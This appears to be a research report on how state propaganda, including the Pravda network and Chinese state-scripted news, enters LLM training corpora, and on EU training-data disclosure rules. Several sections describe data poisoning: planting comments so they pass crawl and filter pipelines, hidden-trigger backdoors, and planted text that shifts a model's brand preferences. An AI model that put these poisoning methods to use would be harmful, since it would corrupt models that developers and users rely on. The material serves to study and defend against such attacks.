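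Even a careful classification can have strange effects when used as a blocklist. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled. By the study's count, controlled outlets now account for 58.3% of the 15.7 million US state media pages in English FineWeb, or about 9.2 million. A developer who blocked every controlled outlet would remove more American pages than Russian ones. Many of those American pages date from years when the database rated these broadcasters independent. The year of the labels also affects measurements. In the 2025 crawls, controlled outlets supply 93% of English state media pages under the 2025 labels, but 82% under the 2022 labels.

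Other list makers choose which sources to include based on their own purposes. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of chatbot answers about three international conflicts. Its most cited sources included Al Jazeera, Turkey's Anadolu Agency and *China Daily* as well as Pravda. A reader who puts Al Jazeera in a different category from Pravda would get a lower figure from the same answers.

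List makers can also face pressure from the sites they name. The Poynter Institute, a US journalism organisation, published an index of unreliable news sites in April 2019 and withdrew it two days later. Some of the listed sites had made legal threats, according to couladin in *Poynter's Index of Unreliable News Websites (excluding satire)*, an online copy of the withdrawn index for use as a blocklist.

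Legal lists have the advantage of being public, and a listed outlet can challenge its inclusion in court, as RT France did unsuccessfully in 2022. But laws differ between countries, and a developer in Moscow could cite Russian law just as accurately to justify blocking independent Russian journalism.

The dispute matters less for the Pravda network than for RT. A blocklist limited to sites that mass-copy text and do no reporting would cover the network without anyone judging its opinions, and a developer would lose very little original material. Blocking RT, by contrast, would remove a record of what the Russian government wants people to believe, which a model may need to explain Russia's position. A developer who doesn't want to exclude such an outlet can train the model on its text less often.

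### How weighting changes a site's share

Most corpora combine sources in proportions that the builders set. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and produced a training mix of 5.93 trillion:

| Source | Share of the pool | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Scientific PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
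| Research papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The builders chose development tests that prioritized science, medicine, mathematics and code, and the data mix reflects this. Raising the share of code and mathematics reduces the share of tokens that come from web pages, including propaganda. It barely changes a propaganda site's share of the text about a topic such as the war in Ukraine, because code and mathematics contain hardly anything about it.

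Within the web text, developers can set weights by topic, taking more pages on some topics and fewer on others. Wettig, Lo and colleagues built WebOrganizer to sort pages this way. Dolma 3's builders used it to sort pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality levels, so they could weight each of the resulting 480 groups separately.

This kind of weighting also excludes about two-thirds of the web documents left after filtering and duplicate removal, reducing them from 9.67 billion to 3.15 billion. Web tokens fell less, from 8.14 trillion to 4.51 trillion, so each appears about 0.55 times on average in the final mix. A page that the builders repeated seven times, the most they allowed, would count about 13 times as much as the average. Whether a well-written propaganda page benefits from this depends on how the quality classifier scores it.

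A hypothetical corpus shows how source and topic weights have different effects. It contains 100 billion tokens, 90 billion from ordinary web pages and 10 billion from trusted sources. Politics accounts for 9 billion of the web tokens and 1 billion of the trusted ones. One propaganda site supplies 0.1 billion of the political web tokens.

| Weighting | Site's share of all tokens | Site's share of political tokens |
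|---|---|---|
| Everything appears once | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| Trusted sources appear four times | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Political web pages appear three times | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| Both changes together | 0.20% | 1.0% |
| Half of the political web pages, chosen at random | 0.05% | 0.9% |

Repeating the trusted sources adds 30 billion tokens, so the site's share falls to 0.1/130, or 0.08%. Tripling political web pages gives the site 0.3 billion tokens out of 118 billion, about two and a half times its original share. Its share of political text hardly changes, because the competing pages triple too. Topic weights therefore have little effect on the balance within a subject, and repeating trusted sources improves it only if they cover that subject.

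To make up for the shortage of text in small languages, Bergmanis and colleagues gave those languages more weight by repeating some of the text up to 2.5 times, which raised Latvian from 9.8 to 22.9 billion tokens. Any Latvian propaganda that passed their filters was repeated along with the rest, so its share of all training tokens rose while its share of Latvian text stayed the same.

### How Pravda links reached Wikipedia

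Trusted sources can pick up material from untrusted ones. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a March 2025 investigation with CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. The links were in 44 language editions, including 922 in Russian, 580 in Ukrainian and 133 in English. Most pointed to crimea-news.com, which the investigators consider the network's first version.

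If an editor adds a claim from one of these sites to a Wikipedia article, a developer who blocks every Pravda address still trains on that claim, and may include it more than once in the training data because Wikipedia is a trusted source. GPT-3's training mix gave Wikipedia extra weight. By DFRLab's figures, Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens (0.6%) but made up 3% of the mix, or five times its share of the tokens. Dolma 3 doesn't give Wikipedia extra weight.

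The links show that this route exists, but not how much propaganda has come through it. A sentence that cites a Pravda site isn't necessarily false or slanted. The network's older regional portals carry a lot of routine local news, and many of the linked articles are biographies or chronologies. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, they include detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which do little to serve the Kremlin. There are also few English links. Dolma 3's pool has 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and even if it contained every page with a link, at most about one in 50,000 of those documents would be affected.

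DFRLab interprets similar biographies in several languages as a sign of coordination, but Wikipedia's volunteers often translate articles between editions and keep the references, which would produce the same pattern. The risk is probably greater in small editions, where fewer editors check sources. DFRLab's investigation found 28 links in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar, both minority languages of Russia.

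CheckFirst has called on the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, to act against such material. Deleting the links would leave the claims they supported in place, so editors would also need to check those claims against other sources.

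## Following planted text through a whole pipeline

The figures so far for crawling, filtering and duplicate removal come from separate studies of different material, so multiplying them gives only a guess. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed the same kind of text through every stage. They simulated planting short texts in the comment sections of ordinary websites and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3. About 0.13% of attempts would get the text into the corpus. That rate depends more on the websites than on the planted text, so it doesn't directly apply to a network that publishes its own articles.

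### Three terms and their values

Graf and colleagues define inclusion probability as the product of three terms:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if an outsider can place text on it. The text counts as captured if it appears in the plain text produced by crawling and extraction, and as not filtered if the page then passes every cleaning step. The vertical bar means "given that", so each term is a pass rate among the pages that passed the previous stage.

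They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for comment sections. They posted nothing on live sites, to avoid harming the people who run and read them. Instead, they took the archived pages and replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. The pass rates were as follows:

| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 pages |
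|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Heuristic filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471), and the whole chain lets through 0.13%. An earlier study found that 250 pages were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

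Whether a page passes the filters depends mostly on the text around the comment. Pages passed all three filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a drop that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The English-language filter, for instance, removes a page because the blog post above the comment is in Japanese or Spanish. If the other two filters treat all languages alike, they would let through about 13.6% of the English pages.

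Graf and colleagues also ran a duplicate filter, which made no difference to whether the planted text survived. The filter compares whole documents, so it wouldn't catch a comment repeated on a hundred different blogs. If they ran it only on their sample, it also had few duplicates to find, because most copies of a page would be elsewhere in the snapshot of some two billion pages. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that duplicate removal works well on copied articles.

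The 0.13% figure is probably too high for real attackers. It counts every page with comments as open to outsiders, but many sites require an account, and many moderators delete spam before a crawler arrives. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only about 23% of pages with comments accept them without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the overall figure to about 0.03%. This correction is rough because the page counts in the breakdown don't match those in the main text, and because opening an account is fairly easy.

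Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents). The comparison makes the threat sound larger than it is, because the 0.13% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Planted comments would outnumber Wikipedia's pages only if somebody tried to post on a very large part of the archived web.

### Advertisements and rewriting

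The same analysis shows that some kinds of planted text hardly ever get into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined programmatic advertisements, which automated auctions place on a page as it loads. Of the more than one million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the scripts that fill the slots.

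A crawler that runs scripts would still collect little of an advertiser's text. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, 75.9% of the ad slots filled with a separate frame, whose text the browser keeps apart from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but it consisted of Google's own topic links and stray code. The protection that kept Glassbridge's articles out of the archive, by contrast, doesn't hold against crawlers that run scripts. The study left out sponsored articles and other paid text that publishers put on their own pages, and separate frames don't keep that text out of a crawl. The Chinese state broadcaster's press release that Llama reproduced was paid text of this sort.

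A further obstacle is synthetic rewriting, the rephrasing by a language model that Nemotron-CC's builders use on low-scoring pages. Graf and colleagues tested what it does to planted text. They took pages that had passed all the filters and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia:

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages where it did |
|---|---|---|
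| A claim that one company or product beats its rival | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful request and answer, with a trigger word | The trigger word | 6.7% |
| A trigger word followed by gibberish | Both | 1.2% |
| A trigger word with the preceding text repeated | The repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting defends well against attacks that depend on odd strings of characters, because a rewriter told to produce encyclopedic prose removes them, but it does little against propaganda, which is already in ordinary prose and needs only its claim to survive. The 65.3% may understate how often a propaganda article's claims survive. A planted comment is unrelated to the page around it, so a rewriter can drop it as clutter, whereas a faithful paraphrase has to keep an article's main claim. But the test used pages that had passed a quality filter, and the low-scoring pages that NVIDIA rewrites may lose more of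 their content.

### From the corpus to the model

In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues tested whether the planted text changes a model. They skipped the pipeline and mixed the text directly into the training data so that they knew exactly how much each model received.

The planted texts favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, Graf and colleagues wrote 60 questions with answers that took the favoured side for reasons such as safety or cost. They used 40 for training and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no planted text.

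To score a model, they compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring the planted side with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would choose the planted side half the time, and models trained on clean data scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added:

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
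|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

One planted token in 100,000 moved the largest base model from 52.5% to 63.7%. A hundred times as much planted text added less than eight more points. So a small share of the training data can shift a base model's preference between two rivals, at least when most of the other text doesn't compare them.

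Larger base models shifted more at the lowest rate, 0.001%, but their training also repeated the planted texts more often, so either size or repetition could explain the difference. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which comes to 52 billion tokens for the largest and 2.6 billion for the smallest. Of these, 520,000 were planted tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest. If each of the 40 planted texts was about 50 tokens long, the largest model trained on each one roughly 260 times and the smallest about 13 times.

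Fine-tuning removed most of the effect. In the largest model, the shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3 and no longer depended on the dose. Doses of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% gave shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. The clean fine-tuned models varied by about five points across sizes, so shifts this small could be noise.

These results are for planted texts formatted as chats, with labels for the user and the assistant. Graf and colleagues also tested texts without labels, which are closer to what a news site publishes. At the highest dose, the unlabelled texts moved the largest base model by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the labelled ones. After fine-tuning, the shift was −0.3 points. This is encouraging for assistants built on contaminated base models, but a preference can disappear from one kind of test and still be present in the model.

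The experiment is only a loose analogy for propaganda about a war. It used forty short texts that were repeated many times and all agreed, and little in the training data contradicted them, while most contested political subjects have plenty of coverage on both sides. The doses were also large for a full corpus. In Dolma 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, or about 59,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each.

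### A network that owns its sites

The Pravda network doesn't need anybody's comment section. For a publisher who owns the site, the first term of the formula is 1, and the rest becomes:

P(included) = P(crawled) × P(extracted) × P(not filtered)

The middle term should also be close to 1, since extraction software is built to keep a page's main text. That leaves the chance that the crawler collects the page, which was a little under 3% for the network's English-language site, and the chance that the page passes the filters.

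As an illustration only, suppose that the site's roughly 40,000 archived pages passed the filters at the same rate as Graf and colleagues' comment pages. At 5.5%, about 2,200 would reach the corpus. But nearly all the site's pages should pass the language step because they are in English. Without that step, the rate is 13.6%, or about 5,400 pages. The 2,200 to 5,400 pages would be between 0.15% and 0.36% of the perhaps 1.5 million articles the site had published by then.

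Neither number is an estimate of how many Pravda pages are in any real corpus. Pages with comments are a poor stand-in for news articles, for several reasons:

- Most run on blogging software, and their mix of subjects, lengths and layouts is nothing like a news aggregator's. A 600-word translation of an agency report should pass the heuristic filters more often than 28.8% of the time, and a two-line Telegram repost should pass less often.
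- Dolma 3's quality threshold depends on the topic. Comment pages cover everything from recipes to software, while most Pravda pages would compete with other political text.
- The planted comments sat on unrelated sites that no blocklist of propaganda would cover. A developer could exclude every Pravda page by its address.
- Each comment page was a distinct document. The network's pages are copies of text that is also on other sites, so duplicate removal would take many of them.

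The heuristic filters alone could change the result substantially. If they passed 60% of the archived pages and the quality classifier still passed 47.1% of those, about 11,300 pages would remain before duplicate removal. If the heuristic filters passed only 10%, about 1,900 would remain.

A direct measurement would replace these guesses, and it would not be hard, because Common Crawl's archive and the tools behind Dolma 3, FineWeb and DCLM are public. A research group could download the 40,000 records, run them through each pipeline and count the pages left after each step. It would also need to compare them with ordinary news pages from the same snapshots, matched for language and length, because a low pass rate means little if Reuters reports pass just as rarely. Deduplication would have to run against the full corpus, since most of the copies are on other sites. The group should then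 search the result for the articles' wording as well as their URLs, because the surviving copy may come from TASS or a blog.

CheckFirst's collection of the network's articles would supply the wording. Searching existing corpora would be quicker, but those that stop in 2024 would contain almost nothing from the English-language site. No published study appears to have run this test on the network's pages, so it is unknown what share of Pravda articles survives, even for pipelines anyone can download.

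### How far Dolma 3 represents commercial pipelines

Graf and colleagues list their reliance on one open pipeline as a limitation. Commercial developers may differ in which pages they crawl, how often they revisit them and how they filter them. Open pipelines alone differ enough to change the answer severalfold. DCLM keeps 1.6% of its raw tokens, while Nemotron-CC includes text at every quality level. There is no reason to expect the pipelines behind GPT-6 or Claude to fall between them.

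Commercial developers also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, so Common Crawl's limits on each site may not protect these developers. A crawler that fetches more pages from each site, or visits news sites every day, could capture far more than 3% of the Pravda network's articles. It could also capture none, if its operators exclude the network. Outsiders can't tell which is happening unless developers describe how they crawl.

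Developers have disclosed little about this in the documents that accompany new models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) points out that OpenAI and Google described the training data only very briefly in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Anthropic says more about how it crawls than about what it collects. Its *Model Training Notice* explains that ClaudeBot collects pages freely available to anyone browsing the web. A passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* adds that the crawler follows robots.txt and avoids pages behind passwords, and that Anthropic conducts "diligence" on its training data. The Stanford researchers found that Anthropic's privacy documentation didn't specify the sources for Claude 4.

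These statements address publishers who want to keep their text out. Following robots.txt does nothing against a publisher who wants to get in.

### What EU law makes developers publish

The European Union's AI Act offers a possible remedy. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. For models already on the market by then, the deadline is August 2027. The requirement covers open models and all stages of training, but not what a chatbot finds by live search.

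Developers have to fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One of the Commission's stated aims is to let researchers evaluate the risks from training data, and these would seem to include propaganda. But the template asks for much less information than researchers would need to do that.

Its most promising requirement is that developers list the top 10% of all the domains they crawled and used for training, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Most websites are small, so a domain with tens of thousands of pages in a crawl would very probably make the list. Developers need to give only the main domain, such as "example.com", so the Pravda network's many subdomains would appear as only a few entries,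 but those entries would be easy to recognise.

The rule has a large gap, though, because it covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, which developers report in a different part of the form, and they don't have to list the domains in it. A developer could comply fully without mentioning a propaganda site that came in through Common Crawl.

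The Commission's wording is also ambiguous. In the template, the Commission asks for a list and suggests supplying it as a downloadable file, but the notice in front of the template refers to a summary of that list "in a summarised narrative form". MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty over the requirement's scope soon after the template came out.

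OpenAI's newest summary shows what a large developer does with this latitude. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release in the EU, runs to seven pages. Set against what an outsider would need to trace a propaganda network, it offers this:

| What an audit needs | What the template requires | What the GPT-6 Astra summary gives |
|---|---|---|
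| The Common Crawl snapshots used | The name of each large public dataset, a link or dates, and how the developer chose any part of it | "Common Crawl", with no snapshot, link or dates |
| The sites that the developer crawled | The top 10% of domains | Categories of site, without names |
| Filters and duplicate removal | No specific field | Mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering, without settings |
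| Blocklists | A general description of measures against illegal content | One list, of sites notorious for piracy |
| The weight of each source | Nothing beyond size in three broad ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens of text |

The categories of site include academic repositories, government resources, document-sharing services, "general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals", but not news. A Pravda site would fit "region-specific portals" as well as a regional newspaper would. This answer does not seem to meet a template that asks for a list of domain names.

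The summary also gives a collection period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI didn't exist in 2013, so some of the "crawled" text presumably comes from someone else's crawl, which the summary doesn't identify.

OpenAI takes steps to apply publishers' GPTBot opt-outs to public web datasets as well as to its own crawling, which could affect the balance between propaganda and news. Reliable outlets bar GPTBot far more often than unreliable ones, so applying the opt-outs to Common Crawl probably removes much more reliable than unreliable news. OpenAI's partnerships with publishers may restore some of the reliable news, but the summary doesn't list the partners or any amounts.

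### Whether outsiders can audit the summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content from OpenAI and five other large developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found none. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, grades four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 against 242 criteria. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency, while Phi-4 got 33%. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it trained Phi-4 on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

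The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, and many more summaries appeared around then. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which includes two of the researchers behind the January search, assessed the summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found that most developers named Common Crawl but not the version they had used, and that none named the specific websites Common Crawl had crawled.

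Later summaries have been little better. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tracker, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to lack one. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's newer models mostly get a C and a D+. The lab's review *Claude Opus 5* notes that Anthropic names no dataset besides Common Crawl, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) describes its private datasets only as "covering diverse domains and content types". The highest grades go to small developers with open data, such as the French company Pleias and the makers of Apertus.

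These grades measure how well a summary serves people who want to exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A good grade doesn't guarantee that the summary has what a propaganda researcher needs, though the two groups need some of the same information. With the snapshot numbers, anyone could use Common Crawl's index to look up which Pravda pages a developer had started from. Filtering might have removed some of those pages, so their number would be an upper limit on how many reached the model by that route. A list of domains would do something similar for the developer's own crawl. The largest developers' published summaries provide neither, so they don't permit an audit.

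Stricter enforcement could fix part of this. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has begun using its powers under the Act to demand information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But according to the notice, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, will not check whether a developer trained on particular content, and no developer has to disclose its filter settings or the mixture of its sources. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue more generally that data disclosure rules often miss their aims because they take too little account of research on what makes disclosures effective.

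A developer could settle the matter for its own models without publishing trade secrets. It could search its finished corpus for the articles in CheckFirst's collection and report how many it found, in which languages, and how often each appeared in training. This count would fit in the template's optional field for other information about data processing. In the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI entered "N/A" in that field.

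## Dilution: share of all text and share of one subject

A source that is negligible in training text overall can still supply much of the text on a narrow subject or in a small language. Researchers have measured this for Chinese state media and for state outlets worldwide, but not for the Pravda network. The sceptics' last argument is that whatever gets past the crawler, the filters and duplicate removal is diluted among trillions of other tokens. The Pravda network's text is certainly a tiny fraction of all training text, but most of the rest is about other subjects and has little bearing on what a model learns about a disputed claim.

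### The token arithmetic

The dilution argument has two premises: the propaganda makes up a tiny fraction of all training tokens (its token share), and a source affects a model in proportion to its token share. If both hold, the propaganda has a negligible effect on every subject.

A rough calculation is enough to check the first premise. The table assumes 500 tokens per article, or a little under 400 English words, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb:

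| What gets into the corpus | Tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| The 40,000 archived pages from the English-language site | 20 million | 1.3 per million |
| All 2.4 million articles from the English-language hub | 1.2 billion | 80 per million (0.008%) |
| All 15 million articles in 47 languages | 7.5 billion | 500 per million (0.05%) |

The archived pages make up about one token in 750,000, assuming that every page passes the filters. That is roughly an eighth of the smallest dose that Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues mixed into their training data. If the articles were twice as long, all the figures would double but still be small.

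The 0.05% in the last row is an upper limit, because it assumes that the crawler captured every article and that filtering and deduplication removed none of them. It also divides text in 47 languages by the size of an English corpus, which would exclude most of that text.

In a multilingual corpus, propaganda's share of the pages would differ greatly between languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* lists 496 million German pages in FineWeb2 and 8 million Latvian ones. If 100,000 propaganda articles in each language got into the corpus, they would make up 0.02% of the German pages and 1.2% of the Latvian ones.

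The first premise therefore holds for English, but the second does not. A model learns almost nothing from recipes, football reports and computer code about how a sentence on US laboratories in Ukraine is likely to continue.

Token share still matters somewhat, because a model may learn nothing from a text that appears only once among trillions of tokens. The number of times a claim appears therefore matters, as well as its share of the text on its subject.

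### Topic share

Topic share is the fraction of the training text on one subject that comes from a given source. Suppose a corpus has *N* tokens, of which *n* are about the subject, and the source wrote *x* of those *n*. Then:

topic share = x / n = (x / N) × (N / n)

If a source's text is all about one subject, its share of the text on that subject is larger than its share of the whole corpus, and the ratio between the two grows as the subject gets rarer. If one token in a million is about the subject, the source's share of the text on it is a million times its share of the corpus.

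In the following invented example, a site has 40,000 pages in a 15-trillion-token corpus, so its token share is 1.3 per million. Its topic share varies widely:

| Subject | Pages from the site | All other pages | Site's topic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war in Ukraine | 20,000 | 10 million | 0.2% |
| Supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| A made-up story about one mayor's villa | 60 | 15 | 80% |

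Perfect deduplication would cut the 80% in the last row to about 6% if the site's 60 pages were copies of one text and the other 15 were each by a different author.

A weakness of topic share is that it depends on how the subject is defined. If the subject is narrow enough, any source can reach 100%, because whoever invents a story supplies all the text about it at first. A high topic share shows that the model has few other sources on that subject, but not that it will present the claim as true. Its training data may include thousands of invented scandals about politicians' houses, and it may continue a new one as gossip. Pages that debunk a story also count as text on the subject, so a good measurement would record whether each page supports or disputes the story.

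### State-scripted text in Chinese training data

The best evidence on propaganda's share of the text about one subject comes from China. In the *Nature* paper *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. CulturaX is a multilingual corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, made by combining, cleaning and deduplicating earlier datasets from Common Crawl.

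They compared it with two collections. The first has 423,134 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The second has 198,693 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. Waight and colleagues call this material "state-coordinated media" and avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it to attack media they oppose.

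The matching works like this:

1. Software divides each document into words, which written Chinese doesn't separate with spaces, and lists every five-word sequence.
2. It scores each pair of documents by cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for identical lists. If each sequence counts once, the score is the number of shared sequences divided by √(a × b), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of sequences in the two documents.
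3. A web page counts as a match if it scores at least 0.2 against any state-coordinated article.

For example, a page with 1,000 sequences and an article with 500 would need to share about 142 sequences, or 28% of the article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs to see whether such overlap meant copying. Among the weakest matches, with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, either between the two texts or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

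The low threshold helps explain why CulturaX still has so many matches after duplicate removal. Two documents of equal length that score 0.2 overlap by only 0.11 on the scale MinHash uses, far too little to count as near-duplicates.

About 3.1 million of the 189.5 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, and was highest for plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The overall rate therefore understates the state's presence in text on plenums by a factor of nearly 15.

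Plenums are an extreme case because they are closed meetings, and most of what anyone can write about them starts with an official communiqué. A match also doesn't mean that the whole page is state media, since most matched pages shared only some passages with an official article. The research assistants most often found that the pair had no common focus, typically because the web page combined several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think the matches come mainly from the spread of standard official wording across the Chinese internet, and less from direct crawling of newspapers with scripted articles.

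Of the matched documents, 12.2% came from a government domain or one of 3,383 known Chinese news sites, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents. The ten domains with the most matches supplied less than 1% of the total, and they included domains belonging to a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. The lists of official and news sites are incomplete, so the true figure is probably above 12.2%. Even so, a developer who blocked every listed site would leave most of the matched text in the corpus.

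State-scripted news appears at about 12 times the rate of Chinese Wikipedia's text when both are measured by matching text on any website. Waight and colleagues found that 0.13% of documents matched Wikipedia's text by this method. Princeton SPIA (2026), the university's public affairs school, reported a widely repeated ratio of 41, but that figure counts only pages on Wikipedia's own domain and leaves out copies elsewhere. The ratio of 41 is correct when comparing domains, since Chinese government sites supply 1.65% of the documents, about 41 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, according to the project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

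The 1.64% figure is also too low for state media as a whole, because it covers only two collections. Waight and colleagues repeated the search with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, China's main state news agency, and 89,793 transcripts from state television. Match rates rose for every subject, including football and the weather, which Xinhua also covers.

### What commercial models can recite

Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the continuation into the real ending took fewer than 40 character changes per 100 characters.

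Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-4o, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. They did at least as well on these as on the ordinary phrases.

The models completed the official openings at least as often as the ordinary ones, even though the official endings were harder to guess. Official Chinese is full of set expressions, which could have made the endings easy to guess, so Waight and colleagues looked up how each ten-word opening continued in a 5% sample of the Chinese documents. In that sample, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one continuation, compared with 6.5% of the official ones.

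However, many of the phrases are slogans that appear on so many sites that completing one doesn't show that a model trained on any particular article. To test for that, the researchers drew a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models reproduced 37 different passages between them, and Claude 3 Opus accounted for 26 of the 50 successful completions. This is good evidence that complete official articles were in the training data. Some of the passages are dull, though, such as Xi's message of condolence after the 2020 explosion in Beirut and the central bank's notice of an interest-rate cut in 2015.

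The team later repeated the phrase test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The software now looks for the ending anywhere in a model's continuation, not only at the start, and the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, which allows more chances for a match. The team also told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it. These changes don't affect comparisons between official and ordinary phrases within a single model, and the newer models still complete the official phrases more often overall.

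### Extra training on state news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They chose it because it had seen very little Chinese, and therefore hardly any Chinese state media. They trained separate copies on three sets of documents:

| Training set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| News articles that followed a government script | To measure the effect of scripted news |
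| Unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched by topic, year and length | To separate the effect of the scripts from that of the subject |
| Chinese web pages from CulturaX without state-coordinated text, matched by length | To show what training on any Chinese text does |

Each copy trained on up to 64,000 documents, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 Chinese-language questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning. If the extra training had no effect, each model's answers should win about half the comparisons.

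After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Training on any of the three sets made the answers more favourable, so part of the shift comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. But scripted articles had the largest effect, larger than that of unscripted articles on similar subjects. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is not and called China a democratic country.

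The result also held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on Chinese translations of the instructions, so post-training data can hide some of what a model learned earlier. The project's page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that the shift also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose scripts share many characters with simplified Chinese.

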